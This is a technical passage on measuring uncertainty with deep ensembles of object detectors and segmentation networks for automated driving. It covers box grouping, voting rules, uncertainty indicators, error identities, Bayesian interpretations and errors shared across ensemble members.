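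Depeweg and colleagues tested the idea on 750 artificial data points in three clusters, with random noise that varied in strength from place to place. The epistemic part of the uncertainty was largest where data were scarce, as it should be, whereas the total uncertainty did not show where more data would help. They used a Bayesian neural network rather than an ensemble, and entropies rather than variances. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that the entropy split and the variance split are two forms of one general law, whose two terms are the members' average uncertainty and their disagreement. For continuous quantities, however, variance is more practical, because entropy can be negative and is therefore awkward to report.

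The ordinary mean and standard deviation can be misleading for angles. If two members estimate a car's heading as 179° and −179°, their estimates differ by only 2°, but the mean is 0°, the opposite direction, and the standard deviation is 179°. Laser-scanner detectors can also confuse the front of a car with its back, so that their headings differ by 180° and any average points sideways. *LiDAR-MIMO* (2022) gets a sensible heading by using the one from the most confident box. Developers who want a spread still have to compute it from the differences between the headings, measured the short way round the circle.

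### Which boxes belong to the same object

An image classifier gives one answer per image, so the ensemble members' answers can be compared directly. Each object detector in an ensemble outputs its own list of boxes, in no common order, and the lists often differ in length. The software has to group the boxes by object before it can compute any spread.

Most methods compare boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Two boxes count as the same object if their IoU reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, two boxes of equal size can be offset along their length by up to a third of that length, which is 1.33 metres for a car 4 metres long but only 17 centimetres for a pedestrian 0.5 metres deep. A single threshold for all classes is therefore much more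 likely to split the boxes for one pedestrian into separate groups than the boxes for one car. Thresholds for camera detectors also do not suit laser-scanner detectors, because two equal boxes offset by a tenth of their size in every direction have an IoU of 0.68 in a camera image but only 0.57 in three dimensions.

Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) compared ways to form the groups in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*. They ran one detector 20 times per image with dropout, but boxes from separately trained members must be grouped too. The simplest method takes the boxes one by one and adds each to the existing group it overlaps most, or starts a new group if that overlap is below the threshold. A variant allows each group at most one box per run. The Hungarian method matches the boxes of one run one-to-one with the groups formed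 so far, minimizing the total mismatch. Density-based clustering forms groups where many boxes lie close together and needs no overlap threshold.

Miller and colleagues rejected detections with high uncertainty, measured as the entropy of each group's average scores. They averaged two error rates, the share of correct detections rejected and the share of wrong ones accepted, at the best possible threshold. Across all images, this average error was 21.6% for the detector without dropout, 19.8% for density-based clustering, and 17.5% for the simple method with an IoU threshold of 0.95 and a same-label rule. Among the variants they tried, the error differed by up to 3.3 percentage points and the detector's accuracy (mean average precision) by up to 5.3. Some variants were less accurate than the detector without dropout. The grouping method can thus matter as much as the choice between two kinds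 of ensemble, so a test report should name the grouping method used.

The threshold of 0.95 probably does not carry over to deep ensembles, because boxes from repeated dropout passes of one network lie closer together than boxes from separately trained networks. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) used 0.7 with a transformer-based detector, and Patel and Jung used 0.5 with a laser-scanner detector. The threshold also limits how much spatial disagreement the software can measure. If one of five members places a car 2 metres away from where the others place it, a threshold of 0.5 excludes that box from the group. The other four may agree closely, and the fifth becomes a separate detection supported by only one member. Miller and colleagues found that, without a threshold, the Hungarian and density-based methods gave many well-placed boxes a large variance because a single stray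 box had entered the group.

Requiring the same label has a similar side effect. Suppose three members label a vehicle "lorry" and two label it "car", with nearly identical boxes. A same-label rule produces a lorry group of three boxes and a car group of two, with no disagreement about the class within either group. The software can compute the class spread only if it groups the boxes by overlap alone. In tests by Miller and colleagues, the same-label rule mostly improved the results, especially for the simple method, which otherwise merged different objects that overlapped in the image. One compromise is to require the same label for the output to the planner, but group by overlap alone to compute the spread.

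It is less clear whether a group may contain two boxes from the same member. Yang and colleagues sometimes found more boxes in a group than there were sets of detections, because one set contained the same object twice or two neighbouring objects had been grouped together. Allowing only one box per set made their results slightly worse, since the extra boxes then became false detections. In the experiments by Miller and colleagues, the best variant with this restriction had a lower error on images with known objects (20.7% against 21.6%), but a higher error when the test also included everyday objects outside the class list (20.2% against 17.8%). A developer who allows several boxes per member should at least count supporting members rather than boxes, because two boxes from one member are not independent support.

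### How many members must find the object

The software also needs a rule for groups to which only some members contribute. Common rules keep a group if at least one member contributes, if more than half do, or only if all do. Suppose that each of five members independently finds a certain pedestrian with a probability of 60% and reports a certain false box with a probability of 5%. Requiring one member keeps the pedestrian in 99% of cases and the false box in 23%. Requiring three keeps the pedestrian in 68% of cases and the false box in 0.1%, while requiring all five keeps the pedestrian in only 8%. Real members often make the same mistakes, so the differences are smaller in practice. *LiDAR-MIMO* uses the majority rule, which had performed best in earlier work.

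Patel and Jung kept a detection only if at least three of the four ensemble members found it. The remaining detections matched 85.8% of the annotated cars in KITTI (Germany) and 39.8% of those in nuScenes (Boston and Singapore). The vote did not cause all of the misses, because the counts include very distant and hidden cars, some of which probably no member found. But it did remove every car found by only one or two members. These are the cars whose existence the members disagree about most, and any spread statistic computed after the vote omits them. When assessing a detector before release, it is therefore better to keep every group, record how many members contributed, and apply the vote only to the detections that the vehicle would act on.

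Finally, the software merges each group into one box. Patel and Jung average the boxes, whereas *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2021) keeps only the most confident one and describes the group's variation with a covariance matrix. This matrix contains the variance of each box coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Yang and colleagues also compute a covariance matrix, but weight each box by the softmax of its score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the largest weight is at most about 2.7 times the smallest, so the weighting changes the result only moderately. *How To Effectively Train An Ensemble Of Faster R-CNN Object Detectors* (2023) merges boxes with non-maximum suppression, among other methods. Most detectors use non-maximum suppression to remove duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that overlap it. With this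 method, the software must compute the spread before it deletes the overlapping boxes.

The merged detection also needs a score. If three of five members find an object with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average over those three is 0.8, the same as if all five had found it with a score of 0.8. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) avoids this by counting a member without a box as a score of 0, which gives 0.48. Yang and colleagues multiply the highest score by the share of members that contributed, which gives 0.54. In their tests on street scenes, this method reduced the calibration error, the average gap between scores and precision, from 11.8% for the detector without an ensemble to 10.4%. Averaging the scores raised it to 14.1%, and using the highest score alone raised it to 13.4%.

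### The spatial and existence indicators

Patel and Jung compute a spatial indicator and an existence indicator for each detection. The spatial indicator is one minus the average IoU over all pairs of contributing boxes. The existence indicator is one minus the average score over all members, where a member that contributed no box scores 0.

For the object that three of five members found, suppose the three pairs of boxes overlap with IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their average is 0.8, so the spatial indicator is 0.2. The five members' scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0 and 0, which average 0.48, so the existence indicator is 0.52.

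The spatial indicator measures spread only among the members that found the object. It would still be 0.2 if all five members had found it and their boxes overlapped equally well on average. If only one member contributes a box, there are no pairs to compare and the indicator is undefined. Because IoU is relative to size, boxes that differ by the same number of centimetres give a larger indicator for a pedestrian than for a car. The variance of the box coordinates in metres does not depend on object size in this way, and may be more useful where the planner needs an object's distance.

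The existence indicator measures confidence, not spread, even though it is computed from an ensemble. If all five members give a score of 0.48, they agree perfectly, but the indicator is 0.52, the same as for the object that two members missed. The indicator can even be computed for a single network, as one minus its score. A high value can therefore mean that the members disagree, that they all give low scores, or both. Developers who want to interpret the indicator as epistemic uncertainty should report the standard deviation of the scores alongside it.

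Counting missing members as zeros also sets a minimum for the existence indicator. If one of four members contributes nothing, the average score is at most 0.75 and the indicator is at least 0.25. Patel and Jung point out that a threshold below 0.25 therefore rejects any detection that a member missed, however high the other three scores are. In an ensemble of five, the minimum is 0.2 with one member missing and 0.4 with two.

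Neither indicator has a value for an object that no member finds, which can distort averages over a test condition. If fog hides the distant cars from every member, only the near cars, which are easier to locate, remain in the average. The average spatial indicator may then be lower in fog than in clear weather, even though the detector performs worse. Developers should report the average spread together with the number of annotated objects that no member detected.

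### Pixels

A segmentation network gives every pixel a probability for each class, such as road, car or pedestrian. All members use the same grid of pixels, so their predictions don't need to be matched. The software applies one of the formulas for class probabilities, usually mutual information, to each pixel, and the results form a map the same size as the image.

Such maps typically show high uncertainty along the edges of objects. Suppose that five members all recognise a car and are almost certain of every label, but two of them place its edge two pixels further to the right than the other three. In the strip between the two edges, three members answer "road" and two answer "car", so the mutual information is about 0.67 nats, close to the maximum for two classes, even though all five agree that there is a car. Part of this disagreement comes from the labels, because a pixel on an edge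 can contain both objects, and human annotators draw outlines differently. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared uncertainty maps with the disagreement among four annotators of lung scans, which lay mostly at the edges. Measures meant for epistemic uncertainty, including mutual information, often picked up this ambiguity, although in theory it is aleatoric.

An uncertainty map with two million values is of little use to a planner or an assessor until software reduces it to a few numbers. The default is to average over the whole image, which can hide a small but important object. A pedestrian who covers 2,000 of the two million pixels, each with a mutual information of 0.6, raises the average by 0.0006. Edges that make up 2% of the image, with an average value of 0.3, contribute 0.006, ten times as much. Summing the values instead doesn't help, and Kahl and colleagues found that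 in images with one foreground object the sum mainly followed the object's size.

*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) systematically examines the alternatives. One is to slide a small window across the image, average within it at each position and report the highest average. In the example, a window about the size of the pedestrian would give a value near 0.6. Another is to average only the pixels above a fixed threshold, but this average can fall when uncertainty rises. With a threshold of 0.3, two pixels at 0.8 and 0.2 give a result of 0.8. If both rise by 0.15, to 0.95 and 0.35, the second pixel also counts and the result drops to 0.65. A third option is to average a fixed share of the most uncertain pixels, say the top 5%. This avoids that problem, but the result depends on how much empty background the image contains, so cropping away the sky would change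 it. A fourth is to average separately over the pixels of each predicted class and then combine the class averages, so that a small class such as "pedestrian" can count as much as a large one such as "road".

Guarino and colleagues tested these methods on ten pairs of data sets, mostly from medicine and biology. For detecting images unlike the training data, the plain average performed close to chance in six of the ten cases, while the class averages were among the best methods. For detecting failed segmentations, the best method averaged the uncertainty of the k most uncertain pixels, where k was the number of foreground pixels. They mainly used dropout but found similar trends with deep ensembles.

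The case against the plain average is weaker for driving. The study's only test on street scenes used networks trained on video-game images and tested on real ones, and the plain average did quite well. Using the same two data sets, Kahl and colleagues got better results from the sum over the whole image than from the worst window when they selected images for labelling. *U-SEG* (2026), a broad comparison of segmentation methods, also slightly favours aggregating over the whole image and finds no clear winner among the uncertainty measures. But these tests involved judging whole images. A number for the whole image works for comparing fog with clear weather, but an alarm about one pedestrian needs a number for that pedestrian.

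*Uncertainty estimates for semantic segmentation* (2024), a study of photographs for car insurance claims, computes such numbers by averaging the pixel values over each connected region with the same predicted class. It also describes the boundary and the interior of each region separately. This helps because disagreement in the interior suggests uncertainty about what the object is, while disagreement at the boundary often concerns only its outline. Without the separation, small objects look more uncertain because a larger share of their pixels lies on the boundary. That share is 36% in a square region of 10 by 10 pixels, compared with 4% in a region of 100 by 100. However, the regions come from the ensemble's prediction. If the averaged output labels a box on the road as "road", the box's pixels become part of the road region, and their disagreement disappears in the road's average.

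Developers can also skip the pixel map and compare the members' outlines directly. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes using the Dice score for this, which is twice the shared area of two regions divided by the sum of their areas. One minus the average Dice score over all pairs of members is the counterpart of the spatial indicator for boxes. Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.8 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.89, and the two measures need different thresholds.

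### Scores set to zero

A detector's confidence threshold also affects the spread. Vassilev and colleagues set every stop-sign score below 0.20 to zero and then took the mean and standard deviation over their five detectors. If three detectors give a sign 0.9 and the other two score it below 0.20, the scores become 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.44. This is close to 0.49, the largest standard deviation possible for five scores between 0 and 1.

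Part of that spread comes from the cut-off. If the two low scores were really 0.19, the standard deviation without the cut-off would be 0.35. If they were 0.21, they would pass the cut-off, and the standard deviation would be 0.34. With the cut-off, lowering both scores from 0.21 to 0.19 therefore raises the standard deviation from 0.34 to 0.44. The effect is relatively larger for faint objects. Scores of 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 have a standard deviation of 0.014, which the cut-off raises to 0.10. If all five scores are just below 0.20, they all become zero, and so does the spread. Developers can avoid these jumps by computing the spread from raw scores saved with a much lower cut-off, and applying the normal cut-off only to the detections that they pass on.

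Counting a miss as a score of zero also makes the standard deviation rise and then fall as more members miss an object. Suppose every member that finds a sign gives it 0.9. The standard deviation is 0 if all five members find the sign, 0.36 if four do, 0.44 if three or two do, 0.36 if one does, and 0 if none does. The spread is the same when four members find the sign as when only one does, and only the mean score, 0.72 with four and 0.18 with one, distinguishes the two cases.

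## What the spread measures and what it leaves out

### The error identity

When engineers measure error as a squared difference, an exact identity connects it to the spread. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for networks that output a number, such as a distance. If y is the true distance, μₘ the estimate of member m and μ* the average of the M estimates, then

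(1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − y)² = (μ* − y)² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ*)²

The members' average squared error equals the squared error of the ensemble's average, μ*, plus the spread. This follows from writing μₘ − y as (μₘ − μ*) + (μ* − y), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because the members' deviations from their average sum to zero.

The five distance estimates used earlier, 20.1, 19.8, 20.4, 19.7 and 20.0 metres, have an average of 20.0 metres and a spread of 0.06 square metres. If the car is actually 23 metres away, the members' squared errors are 8.41, 10.24, 6.76, 10.89 and 9.00, which average 9.06. The squared error of the ensemble's average is 9, so the identity gives 9.06 = 9 + 0.06, and the spread accounts for less than 1% of the members' error. If the car is 20 metres away, the ensemble's error is zero and the spread accounts for all of the members' error. The spread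 is 0.06 in both cases because its formula does not contain the true distance.

Engineers can compute the spread on unlabelled recordings because it depends only on the members' predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby show that the members' average squared error is at least as large as the spread. If the spread is 4 square metres, the members' root-mean-square error is at least 2 metres. A small spread does not show that the error is small. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that strongly biased networks compute very similar functions and therefore agree even on inputs outside the training set. In their illustration, with five small networks fitted to a square wave, the spread followed the error closely but not perfectly.

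The lower bound applies to the members' error, but the vehicle normally uses their average. According to the identity, averaging removes exactly the spread from the members' error and leaves the error of the average. A large spread is therefore a warning about the averaged output only if the average also tends to be wrong on the inputs where the members differ. This is often plausible, since a lack of relevant training data can cause both disagreement and error, but only labelled data can confirm it.

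Classification has similar identities, such as the one for the Brier score in the previous section. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use one for log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. They subtract the loss that even a perfect model would have and split the members' remaining loss into a visible part, which averaging removes, and an invisible part, which the ensemble still has. The visible part depends only on the predictions if the software averages logits, but also on which class is correct if it averages probabilities.

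Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted curves to several families of language models and found that a tenfold increase in size reduces the visible part by 17 to 37% and the invisible part by 32 to 53%. The visible share therefore grows with size, but errors due to the limited capacity of the architecture stay invisible at any size. Members that had shared more of their training before separating also disagreed less, which fits the earlier warning about detectors fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. These percentages may not apply to perception, but developers with accurately labelled distances can compute the visible share for their own detector. It is 0.7% in the example of the car at 23 metres.

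### Members as samples of plausible models

The best-known theoretical argument for the spread is Bayesian. After training, many settings of the weights remain plausible. Bayesian statistics gives each setting w a posterior probability p(w | D), where D is the training data, and averages the predictions of all settings accordingly:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

If plausible networks give different answers for an image x, the training data do not determine the answer. The mutual information between the label and the weights measures how much learning the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. Replacing the integral over the posterior with an average over M samples from it gives the ensemble formula. Nobody can compute the posterior of a modern detector exactly, so the argument depends on whether separately trained networks are an acceptable substitute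 for those samples.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that a few networks from different loss basins represent the posterior's predictions better than many samples from one basin, because outputs change little within a basin and a lot between basins. They tested this on a toy problem with a single input, using 200 runs of a slow but accurate sampling method as a nearly exact reference. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that reference than a standard Bayesian approximation confined to one basin. The approximation's uncertainty was far too low in the gaps between clusters of data, while the ensemble's spread widened there much as it should. Adding members brought the ensemble closer to the reference, but adding samples hardly improved the approximation.

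A Bayesian average assumes that one setting of the weights is correct but that we don't know which. As data accumulate, the posterior contracts onto one explanation, and Wilson and Izmailov expect a deep ensemble to do the same. They consider this mostly desirable, because modern networks can represent so many functions that a good one is probably among them. If the right function is not among them, the posterior contracts onto a wrong one, and the spread shrinks even though the ensemble is wrong.

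Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, finds that a deep ensemble has the same limiting distribution as the posterior when the networks have one hidden layer, the model is correct and data are unlimited. All members then compute the same correct function, so the spread is zero, as it should be. But engineers want the spread when data are scarce, and this result does not cover that situation.

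### Seeds and training data

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defend the spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty without assuming that the ensemble members are samples from a posterior. They use the bootstrap, which imitates collecting a new training set by randomly reweighting the images in the existing one. They train a network on each reweighted set and compute the mutual information of the predictions. As the number of training examples n grows, this estimate and the true Bayesian mutual information both shrink in proportion to 1/n, and their ratio approaches 1.

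To compare this estimate with a deep ensemble, they train networks from several random seeds on every reweighted set. They average the predictions within each set, and the mutual information among these averages is the resampling part, which reflects how much the output depends on the particular training data. The seed part is the mutual information among the individual networks' predictions within a set, averaged over all sets. The two parts add up to the full estimate. A deep ensemble measures only the seed part, and only on the original data. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the comparison took 625 networks (25 reweighted sets with 25 seeds each), plus 25 for the deep ensemble.

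The second and third columns below are slopes of lines fitted through the origin, so they compare typical sizes. The last column shows how well the deep ensemble and the seed part agree on which test inputs are most uncertain, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs, 10 classes) | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
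| ImageNet (1.28 million photographs, 1,000 classes) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ISIC (900 photographs of skin lesions, 2 classes) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| AG News (120,000 news articles, 4 topics) | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

On CIFAR-10, the resampling part makes up about a tenth of the full estimate (0.11/1.11), so a deep ensemble misses little of that estimate. On ISIC, which is probably closest to the situation of a developer with few images of a rare condition, it makes up 40%. For ISIC, Jain and Bates trained only a small network on top of fixed features from a pretrained one. All the ISIC networks therefore shared the same features, and neither part of the estimate includes uncertainty about them.

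The proof needs a large training set and two further assumptions. The model must be correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its weights gives the true probabilities, and identifiable, meaning that only one setting does. Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. Identifiability fails harmlessly when two settings differ only in the order of the network's units, because their outputs are the same. Uncertainty about the weights can then persist even with unlimited data, as Rügamer shows, but the variance of the outputs still goes to zero. The failure is much more serious when two settings agree on all the training data but give different outputs elsewhere.

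The networks in the experiments are also far from the conditions of the proof. In the proof, training finds the single best setting of the weights for each reweighted set, so the seed makes no difference and the full estimate consists of the resampling part alone. In the experiments, the seed part is larger than the resampling part in all four tasks. The experiments still show that a deep ensemble captures most of the variation that developers would see if they repeated the training on reweighted versions of their data. Whether this variation equals the Bayesian quantity remains open.

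### Bias that all members share

A systematic error in the training procedure affects every member. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- approximation error, if no setting of the weights can represent the true relationship
- estimation bias, if limited data and regularisation (settings that favour simple functions) pull the trained networks away from the best setting
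- data uncertainty, because another sample of training data would have led to another network
- procedural uncertainty, because another seed would have done so too
- distributional uncertainty, if conditions in use differ from those in training.

A deep ensemble estimates only the procedural part of epistemic uncertainty. No method that relies on differences between plausible models can measure approximation error or estimation bias, because finding a bias requires knowing the correct answer.

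Some of the bias is reported as aleatoric uncertainty. In the method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the loss for a distance is smallest when a member's predicted variance σ² equals the average squared error of its estimate, whatever the cause of the error. If regularised networks underestimate the distance to a certain type of lorry by 3 metres throughout the training data, and the real noise has a variance of 0.25 square metres, the best value of σ² is 9.25 square metres. The software then reports a large aleatoric uncertainty and a small spread, although better training could remove nearly all of the error.

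Jiménez and colleagues show that a deep ensemble can underestimate epistemic uncertainty. They used an artificial curve that is complicated and almost free of noise on the left, and simple but noisy on the right. An ensemble of ten regularised networks smoothed over the complicated part, where it reported too much aleatoric uncertainty and too little epistemic uncertainty. They then generated 20 new data sets from the same process and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. The outputs of these 200 networks varied more than those of the deep ensemble. Resampling a single data set also gave too low an estimate.

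Jain and Bates found that the data had a smaller effect, but they studied classification and reweighted existing examples instead of drawing fresh data sets, which can contain examples that the original lacks. Neither experiment involves a condition missing from the data-generating process, such as snow for a team that has recorded only in summer.

For safety work, Jiménez and colleagues recommend testing for bias separately on held-out data, combining several uncertainty methods, and treating any epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that developers could reduce. Developers should also look into high aleatoric estimates before attributing them to sensor noise.

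### Conflict and ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, however the ensemble members are obtained. If someone knows nothing about a choice between two classes and regards every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the formula assigns the other 0.72 bits to aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of the plausible models give a probability of 0 and the other half give 1, even though someone in that position knows more, because they have ruled out every probability between 0 and 1. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among the plausible models rather than ignorance.

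Five ensemble members with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have a mutual information of only 0.26 bits, although their scores cover most of the possible range. If the networks all give an unknown object scores near 0.5, the mutual information is close to zero and the object looks like an ambiguous image.

Wimmer and colleagues also require that shifting a set of plausible probabilities leave the epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Mutual information, however, rises from 0.04 to 0.07 bits when probabilities spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 are shifted to lie between 0.6 and 1. Variance stays the same under this shift, but switching to it does not answer the main objection, because the variance for complete ignorance is still only a third of the variance for the split between 0 and 1.

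The experiments by Wimmer and colleagues are worth taking seriously even if one rejects some of these requirements. They trained ensembles of ten networks on images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and compared them with a Bayesian approximation built around a single network. They expected the epistemic estimate to start high with little training data and fall as they added more, and they expected the aleatoric estimate not to fall. But the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three of the four combinations of method and data set, though the images were no less ambiguous. When they reduced the resolution, down to 3 by 3 pixels, the ensembles' accuracy collapsed and the aleatoric estimate rose, while the epistemic estimate (the mutual information) stayed low and almost constant. Both estimates rose when they showed irregular polygons to an ensemble trained on rectangles.

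Unfamiliar objects can increase the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions as well as the mutual information. Developers who record only the mutual information may discard some of the evidence that an object is unfamiliar, so it helps to save the entropy of the averaged prediction too.

### Uncertainty that more of the same data does not reduce

Engineers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Gillis and Trappenberg, for example, write that it vanishes in the limit of infinite data. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition can contradict the usual measure.

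The proof uses an example with two regions, 0 and 1, and a hidden fact J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips independent of J. In region 1, the label always equals J. The mutual information between J and a region 1 label is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so under the usual measure, all the uncertainty about that label is epistemic. A single label from region 1 removes this uncertainty, but no amount of data from region 0 reduces it. Similarly, a detector learns what road edges look like under snow from labelled winter images, not from more summer footage.

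Young therefore distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more data of the same kind would reduce, and uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. The boundary between the last two is gradual in practice. If one training example in 100,000 came from region 1, a set of 10,000 examples would still leave 90% of the uncertainty on average, because most such sets would contain no example from that region.

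The obvious reply is that "more data" was always meant to include different data. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition still holds on this reading, since a modeller who can send a car to drive in winter sees a way to reduce the uncertainty. Young accepts this but answers that practice often follows the narrow definition. Researchers validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it falls as the training set grows, and some systems respond to uncertain inputs by collecting more of the usual data. The dispute is partly about words, but an assessor who reads that an uncertainty is "reducible" should ask which data would reduce it.

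Young's other two theorems concern ensembles directly. The collapse theorem applies to predictors trained across many data sets, each with its own value of J, and graded on their answers for region 1. Since nothing in region 0 reveals J, the best answer is a probability of 0.5. With enough training, every member gives this answer and the disagreement disappears. In the experiment, the label in region 1 differed from J in 10% of cases, which makes the true mutual information 0.368 nats. A faithful sample of the plausible models would give this value, with half its members predicting 0.1 and half 0.9. The estimate from an ensemble of eight small networks started at 0.231 nats, because of their random initial weights, and ended at 0.00035, about a thousandth of the true value. The averaged prediction still had the maximum entropy, but the formula assigned nearly all of it to aleatoric uncertainty.

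The inflation theorem concerns linear models with more weights than training examples. In a case with two weights, the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has the input (1, 0) and the target 2. Training moves w₁ to 2 in every member but leaves w₂ at its random initial value, because x₂ is zero in the training data. For the new input (1, 1), each member outputs 2 plus its own w₂, so the standard deviation of the outputs equals that of the initial weights, α. The developers choose α, and the spread is ten times as large with α = 1 as with α = 0.1, though the training data are the same. If the correct w₂ is 5, the average output is wrong by about 5 with either α.

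In general, the variance of the members' outputs for an input x is α²‖Px‖², where Px is the part of x that points in directions absent from the training inputs. Young checked this formula with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples, and found a median deviation of 1.9%.

Young's conclusion that disagreement depends on the training procedure and not on the epistemic uncertainty seems too strong for the inflation theorem. If we assume in advance that the true weights have a standard deviation of τ, the exact Bayesian variance is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is off by a factor of (α/τ)², which is the same for every input, so the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the Bayesian calculation would. Developers who use labelled data to set an uncertainty threshold, instead of treating the spread as the true uncertainty, would therefore lose little in this model. The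 ranking can be wrong if some unseen directions affect the correct answer much more than others, for example if snow changes it and an unusual paint colour does not.

The theorem also limits the advice to treat the spread as a lower bound. With large initial weights, the spread can exceed the Bayesian epistemic uncertainty. It is still a lower bound on the members' average squared error, because large weights left over from initialization add as much to that error as to the spread.

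### Which assumptions fit a detector

Jain and Bates and Young reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about what the training data determine. In a correctly specified and identifiable model, enough data from one region determine the weights and therefore the outputs everywhere, which can be realistic for a curve with two parameters. In Young's example, no amount of data from region 0 provides information about region 1. A detector with millions of weights is closer to the first case for images that resemble its training data, and closer to the second for conditions absent from that data.

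Neither of Young's theorems about ensembles exactly describes a deployed detector. The collapse theorem assumes training on many data sets with graded answers for the unseen region, and a detector trained once on one data set never gets such answers. Young considers the inflation theorem closer, but its proof covers only linear models without noise. Detectors are nonlinear, and their developers usually stop training early and add regularisation.

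Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. In the example with two weights, it would pull w₂ towards zero in every member. The spread for the input (1, 1) would disappear, but the error of 5 would remain. Large networks can differ in many more ways, but the example shows that small changes to the training settings can determine whether an unseen condition produces any spread. Developers who change the weight decay, the initial weights or the training time should therefore retest an old uncertainty threshold before reusing it.

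Experiments differ on whether ensemble members disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues trained image classifiers on animals and vehicles, and the classifiers disagreed strongly when shown house numbers. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensembles of networks for graph-structured data kept agreeing under changed conditions, even as their errors grew. Members with the same architecture and training data can extrapolate in the same way. The next section covers measured cases in perception.

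For conditions well represented in the training data, the spread of a deep ensemble is a fair estimate of how much the output would change if developers repeated the training. Outside those conditions, a large spread is a good reason for caution because the members cannot all be right, but a small spread is only weak evidence that the output is correct. Developers also can't tell how much error a given spread indicates until they have compared the spread with errors on labelled data from the new condition.

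The table shows how the spread of a deep ensemble responds to common sources of error. Some entries would differ for other ensembles, such as those built by bagging.

| Source of error | Does the spread respond? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training randomness | Yes | The seed is the only difference between members. Averaging also removes much of this error. |
| Few training data | Partly | Scarce data leave more room for the seed to matter, but all members share the same accidental selection of images. |
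| Unseen conditions | Unreliably | The response depends on the architecture, initial weights and regularisation, and members may extrapolate alike. |
| Wrong labels | Hardly | All members learn consistent labelling mistakes. Random ones mostly raise the aleatoric estimate. |
| Limited architecture | No | Every member has the same limits. In familiar conditions, the resulting error may raise the aleatoric estimate. |
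| Missing sensor information | Hardly | Well-trained members agree that the image is ambiguous, which raises the aleatoric estimate. |

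## When all members make the same mistake

A shared error is the dangerous case for an ensemble because the spread is as small as for a correct output. In the tests by Vassilev and colleagues, for example, five detectors of different design all missed the same stop sign. When all members make the same mistake, a monitor in the vehicle raises no alarm, and an assessor who searches unlabelled recordings for a large spread misses the scene. Developers who also use the spread to choose which images to label may never find the mistake. How far a small spread can be trusted therefore depends on how many errors the members share, a question engineers first studied in hand-written programs.

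### Redundant software

In N-version programming, several people independently write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and compares their outputs. The flap control of the Airbus A310 used two programs and disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. Such checks work much like an ensemble's spread, and they miss a mistake that all the versions make. Some engineers even proposed testing programs on inputs without known answers and counting an output as correct whenever two versions agreed.

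These designs assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs, each meant to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the task, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

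Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, the task included checking whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student handled an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and the specification did not cause them. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone.

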